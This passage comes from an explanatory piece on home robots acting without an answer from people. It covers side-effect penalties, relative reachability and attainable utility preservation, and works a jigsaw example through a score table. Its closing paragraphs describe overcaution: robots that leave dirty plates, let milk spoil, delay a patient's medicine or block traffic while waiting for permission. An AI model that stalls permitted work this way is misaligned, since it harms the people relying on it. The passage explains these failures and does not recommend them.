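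Home robots could have the same problem if a company's staff answer questions for absent owners. If a software update made thousands of robots unsure about dishwashers, their questions would overwhelm the staff the same evening.

### Holding back when nobody answers

A robot may get no answer at all, for example because the woman has gone to bed. It can then hold back, doing only what somebody could easily undo. Engineers can build this in with a *side-effect penalty*, which takes points off a plan according to how much it changes:

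*Score = reward for the task − λ × side effects,*

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The robot doesn't need a list of the things that people care about, so in principle the penalty protects objects that nobody thought to mention.

Side effects are hard to measure. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many situations the robot has made harder or impossible to reach. Moving a plate to the kitchen adds little to the measure because the robot can bring it back, while smashing a vase adds more because the robot can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a year later, penalizes an action by how much it changes the robot's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

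Both need something to compare the result with. If the robot compares the room with how it was at the start, it has a reason to stop a guest from eating the cake, because eating it would change the room. Designers therefore often compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

For a simple worked case, let the side effect be the number of minutes it would take to put the jigsaw back as it was, and let λ be 0.1 points per minute. Sliding the jigsaw back off a tray takes one minute, and rebuilding it from the box takes six hours. The rewards are those from the earlier table, in which the robot earned points for clearing things quickly:

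| What the robot does with the jigsaw | Reward | Minutes to undo | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it on the table | 58 | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| Slides it onto the tray | 62 | 1 | 0.1 | 61.9 |
| Scrapes it into its box | 66.5 | 360 | 36 | 30.5 |

The robot now uses the tray. If a visitor's teapot is on the tray, the robot leaves the jigsaw where it is. Any λ between about 0.024 and 4 leads to the same two choices, so the engineer can misjudge λ by a large factor without causing the robot to break up the jigsaw. Nobody had to write a rule about jigsaws, but the robot must know that they take a long time to rebuild. If the robot could photograph this one and reassemble it in ten minutes, it would treat breaking it up as minor, and the woman might disagree.

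The main objection is that some tasks, such as cutting a cake or boiling an egg, require irreversible changes. Clearing a table usually means scraping leftovers into the bin, so a robot with a heavy penalty on anything it can't undo would leave the dirty plates where they are. Exempting changes that the instruction requires works for "cut the cake", but "clear the table" doesn't specify whether the leftovers should go in the bin or the fridge. A robot that always picks the reversible option would put even half-eaten toast in the fridge, so the robot still has to judge what the person would want.

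Doing nothing can be irreversible too. Milk spoils if it stays on the table overnight, and a patient may miss a dose of medicine while the robot waits for permission to bring it. A side-effect penalty that uses doing nothing as its baseline counts neither of these harms. A car that stops in its lane to wait for an answer can easily move again, but the people stuck behind it can't recover the lost time. During the power cut, Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.
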